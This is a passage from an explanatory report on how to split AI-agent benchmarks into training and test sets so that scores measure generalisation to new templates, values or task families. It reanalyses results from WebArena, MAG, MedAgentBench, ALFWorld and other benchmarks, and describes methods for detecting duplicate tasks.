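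The seen group may include templates that the page-reading model never learned from. The model learned only from the 363 successful attempts at the training tasks. If some of the 117 tasks count as seen because of a training task that never produced a success, including them would push D towards zero. A model that reads pages for an agent may also have less opportunity to learn a template's solution than a model that carries out the task. It would therefore be risky to assume that D is also zero for agents trained the way Wei and colleagues trained theirs.

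Lee and colleagues say that WebArena's tasks come from 190 templates. Zhou and colleagues reported 241 when they introduced the benchmark, and *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) repeats that figure. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The difference in template counts could change which tasks are classed as seen. If the count of 190 comes from merging similar templates, some of the 117 seen-template tasks would become unseen under the finer count. Merging more templates would have the opposite effect, and could be justified because WebArena contains differently worded templates for finding the same driving time. A paper that reports results for seen and unseen templates should therefore publish the template label of every task.

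The number of unseen-template tasks, 48, is also surprisingly high. A template is unseen only if all of its tasks are in the test set. If every template had three tasks, drawing 165 tasks at random would leave only about seven unseen-template tasks. Either the selection was far from random, or many templates have only one or two tasks. Such templates may be unusual in other ways, including their difficulty, so the untrained baseline is especially important here.

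Other ways of splitting WebArena leave even fewer unseen-template tasks to compare. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* fills an agent memory with attempts at 724 WebArena tasks and tests on the remaining 88, sampled to preserve the distribution of intents. With three tasks per template, a random sample of that size would contain about one task from an unseen template, which is too few to estimate D.

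Lee and colleagues also tested their method on WorkArena's office tasks, where they could vary how new the test tasks were. They trained on 13 types of task and tested on 14 other types from the same categories, with five tasks per type. GPT-4o improved from 35.7% to 42.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 14.5% to 37.1%. GPT-4o's gain amounts to five tasks, so it could come from a single type. Gemini's gain of about 16 tasks must involve at least four types.

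The "new" types are fairly close to the old ones. For instance, training included ordering an iPad and an Apple Watch, and the test included ordering a MacBook Pro.

Both models scored 0% before and after on filtering lists, a category missing from training. Lee and colleagues found that the page-reading model left out the control that opens the filter menu, which it had never needed in training. This is a convincing example of a skill that did not carry over, but the tasks may also have been too hard for the method to show any gain. When the team tried to collect examples by running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 15 tasks of each filter type, neither model solved any of them. Ideally, a test of carry-over uses tasks that the agent can sometimes solve after training on them.

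### MAG by hand

*MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent works on WebArena's sites from screenshots and writes an instruction for a human user at every step. The team took the 581 WebArena tasks for which they had a recorded success by an earlier agent, and used 407 for training and 174 for testing. They also checked whether the test tasks share templates with the training tasks, which few papers do, and found that 159 do and 15 do not.

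The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B, an open model, first to imitate recorded solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The table compares the model after each stage with GPT-5.5, which was not trained on MAG.

| Model | Seen-template tasks solved | Unseen-template tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B after imitation | 11 of 159 (6.9%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 12 of 174 (6.9%) |
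| Qwen3.5 9B after reinforcement learning | 22 of 159 (13.8%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 23 of 174 (13.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 of 159 (36.5%) | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 65 of 174 (37.4%) |

During reinforcement learning, the trained model's success rate doubled on seen templates but did not change on unseen ones. The unseen templates don't seem to be harder in general, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better on them. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the trained model depends on familiar templates.

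Fifteen unseen-template tasks are too few to support that interpretation. At a success rate of 13.8%, the trained model would solve about two of them on average, and it solved one.

The trained model's success rate is 7.2 points higher on seen templates. Newcombe's method, which combines the separate uncertainty of two percentages and works reasonably well for small groups, gives a 95% interval of −16 to +15 points for this difference. The data are compatible with a large advantage on seen templates or a similarly large disadvantage.

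**An exact test.** Suppose that templates made no difference and chance alone decided where the 23 successes fell among the 174 tasks. The probability that none fell among the 15 unseen-template tasks would be

(151/174) × (150/173) × … × (137/160) ≈ 0.108,

where each factor is the chance that the next of the 15 tasks is one of the 151 failures. The probability of exactly one is 0.272. Together, the chance of one success or none is 38%. Fisher's exact test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.70.

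No score on these 15 tasks could have shown convincingly that a model with this success rate did worse on unseen templates. Even if the model had failed all 15, with 22 successes on seen templates, the corresponding chance would still have been 12%.

**The difference of gains.** From imitation to reinforcement learning, the gain was 6.9 points on seen templates and zero on unseen ones, so D is 6.9. But imitation already used the training templates, so this baseline leaves out any advantage the model had picked up by then. The better baseline is the model before any training on MAG, which solved 14 of the 174 tasks. D then depends on how many of those 14 were among the 15 unseen-template tasks:

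| Unseen-template tasks solved before training | D |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 points |
| 1 | +5.7 points |
| 2 | +13.0 points |

One task more or less changes the conclusion from "no advantage" to "nearly all the improvement came from familiar templates".

Only 19% of the untrained model's steps followed the required output format, compared with about 97% after imitation training. Some of its failures were therefore formatting errors unrelated to the task, and learning the format could help on every template.

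GPT-5.5 can replace the missing baseline as a measure of how hard the two groups are. The trained model trails it by 22.6 points on seen templates and by 40 on unseen ones, a difference of 17.4 points. Gan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 solved 47 tasks that the trained model didn't, and that the trained model solved five that GPT-5.5 didn't. Those figures give a rough 95% interval for the difference of about −9 to +43 points at best. GPT-5.5 is also an imperfect control because a task that is easy for a large model may not be easy for a small one, and because GPT-5.5 specified clicks by screen position while the trained model chose from numbered elements.

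All these calculations treat the 15 tasks as independent, but the tasks probably come from fewer than 15 templates, which would make the true uncertainty larger. Gan and colleagues also resample tasks to compute the intervals they publish for their other comparisons, so those intervals have the same problem.

Gan and colleagues say that the unseen group is too small for firm conclusions, but that readers should treat the training results as largely generalisation within templates. Both statements are right. The second is true because 91% of the test tasks use templates from training, and it would be true even if the model did equally well on new templates.

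### Gains on templates left out of practice

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, provide evidence that training can help well beyond its own templates. They wanted to know whether an agent fails because it can't work out the solution or because it can't operate its scaffold. They invented "rehearsal" tasks, whose instructions spell out every operation, so the model practises using the scaffold without having to work out a solution.

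One of their benchmarks was MedAgentBench, in which an agent looks up entries in patient records and adds new ones. The team built rehearsal tasks from four of the benchmark's ten templates. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on successful solutions recorded in other scaffolds, with and without rehearsal in the scaffold used for the test. The results below are averages over three training runs.

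| Template | What the task requires | Rehearsed? | Without rehearsal | With rehearsal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read | Yes | 5.6% | 86.1% | +80.5 |
| 4 | Read | Yes | 18.2% | 76.4% | +58.2 |
| 3 | Write | Yes | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.4 |
| 8 | Write | Yes | 0.0% | 6.9% | +6.9 |
| 1 | Read | No | 1.4% | 40.3% | +38.9 |
| 5 | Read, then write if needed | No | 33.3% | 73.6% | +40.3 |
| 6 | Read | No | 10.8% | 53.0% | +42.2 |
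| 7 | Read | No | 0.0% | 22.6% | +22.6 |
| 9 | Read, then write if needed | No | 4.2% | 48.6% | +44.4 |
| 10 | Read, then write if needed | No | 1.4% | 15.3% | +13.9 |

Scores rose on all six templates without rehearsal, by an average of 34 points (95% interval about 21 to 47, treating each template as one observation). If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise about once in 64 times. This is solid evidence that practice on some templates improved results on others.

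Annotators classified a sample of failures by cause. The failure rate on this benchmark fell by 26.6 points, and fewer errors in using the scaffold accounted for 19.1 of those points. The agent made more invalid calls but submitted its answers incorrectly much less often, which helps on tasks from any template.

The paper uses the result to argue that rehearsal did not leak task knowledge, since the gain was almost as large without it. The average gain was 34.0 points on the six unrehearsed templates and 36.6 on the four rehearsed ones. That comparison is much weaker because gains on the four rehearsed templates ranged from 1 to 81 points. An interval for the difference between the averages, accounting for this variation, extends about 60 points in each direction, so their similarity could be a coincidence.

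The two rehearsed reading templates gained 69 points on average, twice as much as the three reading templates without rehearsal. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues suggest that rehearsal covered the same request patterns and that the rehearsed templates are easy anyway. There are too few templates to rule out either explanation.

The model had probably seen even the "never rehearsed" templates. The team divided MedAgentBench's tasks so that each type appears in both training and test, so the recorded solutions probably included all ten templates. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional practice on some templates. It doesn't predict the result for a template the model has never met in any form. Measuring that would require a split in which training and test share no templates.

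Results from Xi and colleagues suggest that gains from training are mostly limited to the training environment. They trained models of three and seven billion parameters in each of five environments: a shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Then they tested every model in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training, while the average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

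The larger model gained an average of 41 points in familiar environments and 3 in new ones. The difference of about 38 points reflects more than shared templates, because a new environment also has different actions and presents information differently.

Those averages include both large gains and large losses. Training the larger model on the search tool raised its success rate in the shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training it in the grid world lowered that rate to 10.3%. A developer who tested carry-over in only one other environment could therefore easily misjudge it.

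### Auditing a model from outside

Computing D requires a list of training tasks and a copy of the model from before training. Outsiders have neither for a commercial model and a public benchmark. They can still compare the benchmark's tasks with similar tasks that don't belong to any benchmark, in what is called a matched-control audit.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, first looked for ways that test material could reach the agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They confirmed that it had entered through the scaffold or its inputs in four of nine benchmark setups, and they could not rule out any of the routes they examined in any setup. Because an open route doesn't show that the score changed, they also tried to measure the effect on scores in SWE-bench Verified, the set of public bug reports.

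The experiment paired SWE-bench tasks with control bug fixes from outside the benchmark but in the same software project. The two fixes in a pair had to be less than about a year apart, with reports of similar length and a similar number of changed files. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then read each bug report, without access to the code, and named up to three files they expected the fix to change. A model that remembered SWE-bench should do better on the benchmark tasks than on the controls.

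Some bug reports mention the file, which gives away the answer. Yang and colleagues dropped a pair if either report mentioned it, so that the filter could not favour one side. This left 100 of the 199 pairs.

GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of ten points. DeepSeek's figures were 64% and 57%. Yang and colleagues then calculated the uncertainty for GPT-4.1's gap in more than one way:

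| Method | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts equally, resampling pairs | +10.0 points | −3 to +23 |
| Every project counts equally, variation between projects | +10.9 points | −11.6 to +33.4 |

The pairs come from only ten projects. A model may have learned one project's code very well and another's hardly at all, so pairs from the same project are related, like tasks from one template. Accounting for this widened the interval by 73%. Part of the increase comes from weighting the projects differently, but resampling projects and then the pairs within them gave a similarly wide range, from −12.8 to +33.4.

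The audit therefore neither confirms nor excludes a sizeable effect of exposure. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not fix two other problems. People selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, so a model that was not trained on them might still score higher on them than on the controls. The controls were also public before GPT-4.1's training data ended, and if exposure raised the model's score on those too, the gap will be smaller than the true effect.

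## Choosing what to hold out and splitting the configurations

A benchmark builder should decide which claim the score is meant to support before splitting the configurations, because the claim determines what training and test may share. A score supports a claim about new customers only if the test customers don't appear in training, and the same applies to new kinds of request.

### Four levels of generality

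*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) argues that the more general the claim, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. It distinguishes four levels of generality, which the table applies to an airline agent.

| Level | Example of a claim | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | The agent changes flight dates in the current booking system | Samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
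| Task-specific | It still does so after the system's layout changes | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | It handles any request from the airline's customers | Tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | It also writes software and controls a robot | Domains | 0 of 2 |

The counts are dated, since they cover 17 benchmarks that existed in mid-2024. Only five held out what their level required. Another five held out something else, and seven had no held-out set. The count was generous, because a stated plan to add a held-out set was enough to qualify as having one. It was also partly guesswork, because the intended level was unclear in many of the benchmark papers.

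At the task-specific level, the main danger is that the world changes after training. Benchmark builders can't simulate every change to a website, so Kapoor and colleagues advise them to pick the likely ones, such as a new layout, and keep these secret so that developers can't tune their agents to them.

"Tasks" is too coarse a unit to hold out for a domain-general test, because a flight change with new dates and a request to add a bag can both count as new tasks. A value-disjoint split, where training and test may share templates but no filled-in values, is enough for the distribution-specific claim. A domain-general claim needs at least a template-disjoint split, where no template occurs in both training and test, and it is more convincing if the builder also withholds whole task families or websites.

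### What existing benchmarks hold out

Three widely used benchmarks have test sets that differ from the training tasks to different degrees.

| Benchmark and test set | Test tasks | New in the test | Shared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, "seen" | 140 | Positions, number and look of objects | Rooms and types of chore |
| ALFWorld, "unseen" | 134 | Rooms | Types of chore |
| AppWorld, normal | 168 | Scenarios | Apps |
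| AppWorld, challenge | 417 | Scenarios and some apps | Other apps |
| Mind2Web, cross-task | 252 | Individual tasks | Websites |
| Mind2Web, cross-website | 177 | Websites | Subject areas |
| Mind2Web, cross-domain | 912 | Websites and subject areas | Common web operations |

**ALFWorld.** The "unseen" tasks in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) take place in rooms that don't occur in training, but all six types of household chore occur in both training and test. A high score on these tasks therefore supports a claim about new rooms, not new chores. In the text version, the paper's own agent solved 40% of the seen tasks and 35% of the unseen ones. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers trained the agent eight times and picked the best run for each set by its score on that set.

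Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, made ALFWorld a harder test by withholding two of its six types of chore from training: cooling an object before putting it away, and putting away two objects. After reinforcement learning on the other four types, a four-billion-parameter model solved 82% of tasks of those types and 44% of tasks of the withheld types. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 95% and 86%, respectively.

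Some of that gap probably reflects difficulty. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a different model on ALFWorld without any training. It solved 30% of the simplest chores, which involve putting away one object, but only 6% of the cooling chores and 0.2% of the two-object chores.

Cooling may also be less new than it appears, because the heating chore in training has the same steps. In both, the agent finds an object, takes it to the fridge or microwave, cools or heats it, and puts it away. If tasks that need the same kind of solution count as one family, heating and cooling belong together, and only the two-object chore is clearly different. Separate scores for the two withheld chores would show how much this matters.

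**AppWorld** is a benchmark in which the agent writes code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Spotify. It has 750 tasks from 250 scenarios. *ProST* (2025) reports 105 tasks for training, 60 for validation and the rest for two test sets. According to *ExpHarness* (2026), the 168 normal test tasks come from 56 scenarios and the 417 challenge tasks from 139, which is three tasks per scenario. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 165 tasks and 55 scenarios, which is the same ratio. These numbers are consistent with a split that keeps all tasks from a scenario in the same set, as a template-disjoint split requires if each scenario counts as a template.

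According to *Position* (2026), the challenge tasks also need apps that the agent sees only in the test. But *ExpHarness* describes these tasks as harder, with longer sequences across several apps, so a lower score on the challenge set doesn't show how much the new apps matter unless an untrained agent does equally well on both sets.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on real websites. It withheld two of five broad subject areas for the cross-domain test and some websites from the other three for the cross-website test. It then put a random 20% of the remaining tasks in the cross-task test and used the other 1,009 for training.

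Their best trained model chose the right next step 52.0% of the time on the cross-task test, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% in new subject areas. New websites made the task harder, but changing the subject as well made little difference. A builder who can run only one of these tests would probably learn more from holding out websites than from holding out a subject whose websites resemble those in training.

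Differences in difficulty account for part of the 13-point gap between familiar and new websites. GPT-3.5, which was given only three examples, had a gap of about one point, and GPT-4, on a sample of 50 tasks per test, had a gap of six. That leaves roughly seven to 12 points that training would explain. Some of this benefit may come from overlapping tasks instead of familiar websites, because the cross-task test is a random split. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably been trained on similar tasks. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) also found that the cross-task set overlaps with the training set, and they amended the cross-task set before using it.

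### Why a random split fails

Random splits fail most severely when a benchmark contains many variants of each task. Suppose a builder makes ten variants of each of 50 parent tasks, then puts a random 100 of the 500 in the test. A test task has no sibling in training only if its nine siblings are all in the test too. The probability is

(99/499) × (98/498) × … × (91/491) ≈ 0.00000035,

or about 4 in 10 million. On average, seven of the nine siblings are in training. The test may still be useful for measuring success with new values, but it contains practically no new problems.

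The solution is to choose ten parents at random and put all their variants in the test, so that no test task has a sibling in training. This makes the score less precise, because results on siblings are correlated. If the correlation is again 0.5, 100 tasks from ten parents are equivalent to 18 independent ones. The random split spreads its 100 tasks over nearly all 50 parents, so they are equivalent to about 53. For an agent that solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points with the random split and 23 with the split by parent.

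Even an unlimited number of variants of ten parent tasks would give only as much information as 20 independent tasks. The builder therefore needs more parents, or has to train five agents and hold out a different ten of the 50 parents from each, so that every parent is used for testing once. The average score then measures the training method rather than any one agent.

### Splitting by linked groups

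Siblings are easy to keep together if the builder knows every task's parent. But tasks can also share a customer, a database or a solution. The following procedure covers all of these:

1. Record each configuration's template, filled-in values, starting state and solution. The tool calls from a successful run can serve as the solution.
2. Link any two configurations that share something the claim requires to be new.
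3. Put each linked group entirely on one side, including configurations that are linked only through others.
4. Reserve some groups as a validation set for choosing prompts, checkpoints and settings.
5. Check the finished sets for anything that should not occur on both sides.

Here are six invented airline tasks:

| Task | Template | Customer | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Move a flight if the fee is low | Ana Ruiz | Check fee, rebook |
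| B | Move a flight if the fee is low | Tom Okafor | Check fee, rebook |
| C | Add a bag | Tom Okafor | Add bag, charge card |
| D | Add a bag | Mei Lin | Add bag, charge card |
| E | Travel on another day within a budget | Sam Patel | Check fee, rebook |
| F | Cancel a booking | Lea Novak | Check policy, cancel |

If the claim is about new customers, only B and C belong together, because they share Tom Okafor. If it is about new kinds of request, A and B belong together, as do C and D. E joins A and B because it has the same solution. A program that compared only template names would have treated E as new.

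If the claim is about new customers making new kinds of request, tasks are linked when they share either a template or a customer. A and B share a template, B and C share a customer, and C and D share a template, so A to E form one group and only F is separate. In a real benchmark with few customers, such chains can link nearly all the tasks and leave nothing to split.

The builder can break this chain by giving C a new customer or dropping C. It is easier to avoid chains by dividing the customers into two pools before generating any tasks. Some links don't matter for the claim. For example, all six tasks depend on the airline's policy, but a test of an agent for this one airline doesn't need a new policy.

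Running an untrained agent on all the groups before assigning them helps give each side a similar mix of easy and hard ones. This makes scores on the two sides easier to compare, although the balance will be rough if there are few groups.

The validation set should differ from the training set as much as the test set does. If the test set has new templates but the validation set has only new values, developers may select the checkpoint that has best learned the training templates. Developers can instead avoid making any choices based on validation results. Che and colleagues, for instance, trained for a fixed number of steps and tested the final model.

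The final check should use the actual lists, because published totals can be wrong. Deng and colleagues report 73 websites in Mind2Web's training set and 73 in its cross-domain test set. The two sets should have no websites in common, which would make at least 146 in the whole dataset, but the reported total is 137, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Separate values and one withheld family

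In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) show how to build training tasks around an existing test. They trained a four-billion-parameter model, PrivEsc-LLM, for a security exercise in which the agent starts with an ordinary account on a test computer and must gain administrator rights. They tested it on a public benchmark with 12 scenarios.

For training, they wrote generators for ten families of security weakness. A seed fixes the user names, passwords, file locations and other details of each task. They separated the sets in four ways:

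- Training and validation tasks take their values from separate pools. In one family, for example, training uses 24 programs and validation uses three others.
- The generators cannot produce values that appear in the benchmark, such as its passwords and file paths.
- A program scans every recorded solution before training and rejects any that contains a benchmark value.
- No generator covers the family of one benchmark scenario, which involves the container software Docker.

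The scan is useful even though the generators already exclude those values, because a larger model produced the recorded solutions and could have typed a password it remembered from the public benchmark. The researchers found no benchmark values in the training data and no overlap between the two pools.

They also made every decision about training using the generated tasks alone, then ran the finished model ten times on each benchmark scenario:

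| Benchmark scenarios | Number | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Family in training, new values | 10 | 100 of 100 |
| No direct counterpart in training | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Family withheld from training | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 12 | 112 of 120 (93.3%) |

The model solved 40.8% of runs before training, so the perfect result on ten scenarios is strong evidence that it can handle new values in familiar families. The scenario with no direct counterpart adds little evidence, because the untrained model already solved it.

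All eight failures were on the withheld family. Normann and colleagues conclude that the training transfers within families but not across them, but they also write that transfer across families "remains open". The second statement is safer, because ten runs of one scenario measure the agent's reliability on that scenario but provide only one example of a new family. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, solved the same scenario in all ten runs, so success there may depend mostly on a model's prior knowledge.

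The overall score of 93.3% depends on how many families the researchers withheld. If they had withheld three scenarios instead of one, with the same success rates, the score would have been 80%. Separate figures for familiar and withheld families are more useful than the average. The researchers also chose the ten training families to cover most of the benchmark's categories, so the score doesn't show how the agent would do on a computer with weaknesses nobody had anticipated.

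The validation set let Normann and colleagues detect a decline during reinforcement learning that they would have missed by watching only the training tasks. They tried four reward formulas and tested each version every 100 steps. Success on training tasks stayed high throughout, but in one version, which gave a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, validation success fell from a peak of 90% to 75%. Agents trained with that bonus often tried familiar solutions before looking for evidence that they would work.

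In the other three versions, success fell by three to eight points from the peak. These drops are less convincing because each score came from 100 runs, and the best of ten such scores will be about five points too high by luck alone. This bias doesn't affect the 93.3%, because the selection didn't use the benchmark. But the validation set couldn't reveal the weakness on the withheld family, because it didn't include that family either. A team that wanted to improve at new families would need to withhold at least two, one for validation and one for the test.

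### New templates on familiar websites

VisualWebArena is a benchmark of 910 tasks on a shopping site, a forum and a classified ads site. According to Verma and colleagues, the tasks come from 233 templates, with about four tasks per template. In September 2026, Che and colleagues divided each site's templates between training and test, so the two sets cover the same sites but share no templates. They trained on data from 437 tasks and tested on 201 others.

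One experiment tested whether practice at predicting the next web page helps an agent even when the rewards are random. The number of test tasks that the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80. The training and test tasks shared no templates, so the agent is much less likely to have improved by learning solutions to test templates, as it might have with a random split. The gain is still uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.04 was calculated as if tasks from the same template were independent.

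The PrivEsc-LLM test mostly measures performance on new values in familiar families, while the VisualWebArena test measures performance on new templates on familiar websites. Che and colleagues do not report separating the values in VisualWebArena, so the same product or user could appear in both training and test. They also left out test tasks that change a site, such as placing an order, because parallel attempts would have interfered with each other. Their result therefore applies to looking things up, not to buying or posting.

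Splitting by template can still put equivalent tasks in both the training and test sets, because two differently worded templates may ask for the same thing. WebArena, for example, has two templates that ask for a driving time. Finding such pairs requires comparing the tasks themselves, since their template labels differ.

### Private sets, frozen sets and fresh seeds

A good split can lose its value if developers later see the test tasks. Benchmark builders commonly deal with this in three ways, each of which protects against a different problem.

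A private set stays with the benchmark's operator, who runs the agents and publishes only the scores. It needs the same grouping as a public set, because a secret variant of a public task is still closely related to that task. Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, so it helps to publish a sample from separate groups. When a model runs on its developer's servers, testing it sends the developer the task instructions, which also limits privacy.

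Scores on a frozen set of tasks can be compared over time, but the set may be public. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) fixed 68 workplace tasks and their checking code. When Xiao ran the same models with four releases of one scaffold, the number of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved in all three attempts ranged from 15 to 25. If the tasks had also changed between releases, Xiao could not have told whether the scaffold caused the difference.

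Xiao calls the 68 tasks a "frozen holdout" but says that they are not a permanently unseen test, and that publishing them increases the risk of overfitting. To reduce that risk, Xiao recommends releasing new tasks in stages and keeping records of tasks retired because they leaked, became too easy or needed repair. Xiao also favoured tasks on which six trial models got different results, so the 68 tasks are not a random sample of office work. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would complete 60% of ordinary requests.

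Fresh seeds are an option when a generator makes the tasks. The builder publishes some seeds and later tests the agent on new ones. Since both sets come from the same generator, they should be equally hard on average, and a higher score on the public seeds suggests that the agent has memorised those configurations. The following invented scores show what the comparison can and cannot detect:

| What the agent has learned | Public seeds | Fresh seeds | New templates |
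|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from this benchmark | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The public configurations | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| The templates | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In the last row, training raised the score by 20 points, but the score is the same on public and fresh seeds because the learned procedure works for any values. An equal score on fresh seeds is therefore evidence against memorised answers, but not against training on the templates. If the generator is public, developers can make as many practice tasks from its templates as they like, even if the test seeds are secret.

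Small leaks are also hard to detect. For an agent that solves about half the tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires around 1,600 independent configurations in each set, compared with about 100 for a 20-point gap.

A new seed can also repeat a configuration used in training. If a template has only 100 possible combinations of values and training used 50 random seeds, the chance that a new seed does this is about 40%. The builder should compare the generated tasks, not just the seed numbers, or use separate pools of values, as Normann and colleagues did. The builder should also record the generator's version with each seed, because a small change to the code can make the same seed produce a different task.

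### When the aim is to train on every common task

Withholding templates from training can make an agent worse at its job. If an airline's customers make 30 kinds of request, the airline should want an agent trained on all 30, and a test on a 31st kind that nobody asks for would be of little use. On this view, a high score on familiar templates simply reflects good preparation. Kapoor and colleagues accept a version of this argument when they grant that STeP's fixed routines make sense for tasks known in advance.

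The objection is right about what the airline should train on, but the airline still needs a held-out set with new values to check that the agent hasn't just memorised individual bookings. The most convincing test would use real requests that arrived after training ended, including some from new customers, some affected by any changes to the booking system, and a few that nobody had planned for.

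How much those unplanned requests matter depends on how common they are. If a share *c* of requests belongs to familiar kinds, the agent's overall success rate is

*c* × (success on familiar kinds) + (1 − *c*) × (success on new kinds).

Suppose the agent solves 90% of familiar requests and 40% of new ones. A test on familiar templates alone will give 90%, however many real requests are new. If 95% of real requests are familiar, the agent will solve 87.5% overall, so the test is only slightly too optimistic. If 70% are familiar, the agent will solve 75%. An airline that relies on this test therefore also needs evidence of how many real requests fall outside the 30 kinds.

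The airline can estimate success on new kinds of request without weakening the final product by training one version with several families withheld, testing it on those families, and then training the final version on everything. This requires a second training run, and the estimate is approximate because the final version has broader training.

The objection is weakest when developers publish a score on a shared benchmark. Readers will compare a model trained on the benchmark's templates with models that were not, and may assume that the highest-scoring agent is the most capable. Xiao suggests labelling each entry as zero-shot (no training on such tasks), tuned or exposed to the benchmark. Developers could then train on whatever suits their product, and readers would know which scores come from agents with prior training or exposure.

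## Checking two sets of configurations for duplicates

Because a template-disjoint split can still leave equivalent tasks on both sides, the builder also has to compare the training and test configurations. Methods range from a search for exact copies, which takes seconds but finds nothing else, to having a language model read the tasks in pairs, which takes the most computation.

The five test tasks related to the flight task show what each method detects. The training instruction was "Move Ana Ruiz's flight from 3 May to 5 May if the fee is under $50". The test tasks were an exact copy, a version with new values, a paraphrase, a version the agent must refuse because the fee is too high, and a request to add a bag to the same customer's booking. The hard part is flagging the paraphrase without also flagging the bag task.

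### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Identical files always get the same code, and with a function such as SHA-256, different files practically never do. The builder computes one code per configuration and looks for codes that appear in both sets.

Hashing the whole configuration finds only the exact copy, while hashing just the instruction also finds the must-refuse task. Separate hashes for the instruction, the starting state and the success check are therefore worth storing, because two tasks with the same instruction but different starting states may have different right answers.

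One extra space or a saved creation date changes the hash, so the builder should remove such details before hashing. Hashes work best on attached files, which people tend to copy unchanged. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trains an agent for office work on documents found online, compared the hashes of its attachments with those of the files in two benchmarks, GDPval and OfficeQA, and found no matches.

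### Shared runs of words

The most common check flags a training task and a test task if they share an n-gram, which is a run of *n* consecutive words. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI checked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

The exact copy and the must-refuse task share all 16 words of the flight instruction. The version with new values shares at most five in a row, "if the fee is under". The paraphrase shares at most two, such as "3 May", and so does the bag task, with "Ana Ruiz". No value of *n* flags the paraphrase without also flagging the bag task.

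The check would also miss copies of short instructions, even exact ones, because an instruction with fewer than 13 words can't contain a 13-word run. The builder should compare such instructions in full.

Long matches can also be harmless. Yang, Chiang and colleagues give an example of two algebra questions that have different statements to judge but the same answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). Agent tasks contain even more boilerplate, including tool descriptions and company policies.

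Replacing names, dates and amounts with placeholders before the comparison helps find sibling tasks, which share a template. The original task and the version with new values then both read "Move NAME's flight from DATE to DATE if the fee is under AMOUNT", so they match on all 13 words. This match is a problem only if the score is meant to measure success on new templates.

### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

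Jaccard similarity doesn't require the shared words to be consecutive. For the sets of words *A* and *B* in two instructions,

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. The original and the new-values task each have 15 different words and share nine, so their similarity is 9/21, or 0.43. The sets can also consist of short runs of words, which makes word order count. The table ignores capitals, punctuation and the possessive "'s".

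| Test task | Longest shared run | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 16 words | 1 | 1 |
| New values | 5 words | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrase | 2 words | 0.31 | 0 |
| Must refuse | 16 words | 1 | 1 |
| Other template | 2 words | 0.12 | 0 |

Comparing single words finally gives the paraphrase a higher score than the bag task. But a threshold of 0.3 would probably also flag many unrelated airline tasks that share a customer, a month and the word "flight".

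Comparing a million training documents with a thousand test documents takes a billion comparisons. MinHash speeds up each comparison by estimating the Jaccard similarity from short signatures. A hash function gives each word a fixed number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document.

Each of the 21 words in the original and the new-values task is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two instructions' smallest numbers match exactly when that word occurs in both, so the chance of a match is 9/21, which is the Jaccard similarity.

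Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each instruction a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates their similarity, J, with a standard error of √[J(1 − J)/100], or about 0.05 here.

The program can also skip most pairs by cutting each signature into 20 blocks of five numbers and comparing two tasks only if all five numbers match in at least one block. For two tasks with similarity J, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% for a similarity of 0.8 but only 5% for the paraphrase. MinHash with these settings therefore works well for finding lightly edited documents but poorly for finding reworded tasks.

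Similarity scores are easier to interpret with a reference value. In *Agent-R²*, the highest similarity between an attachment and a benchmark document was 0.125. Two different issues of the same US Treasury bulletin scored 0.36, so even a document from the same series as a benchmark file would probably have scored noticeably higher.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity,

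cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

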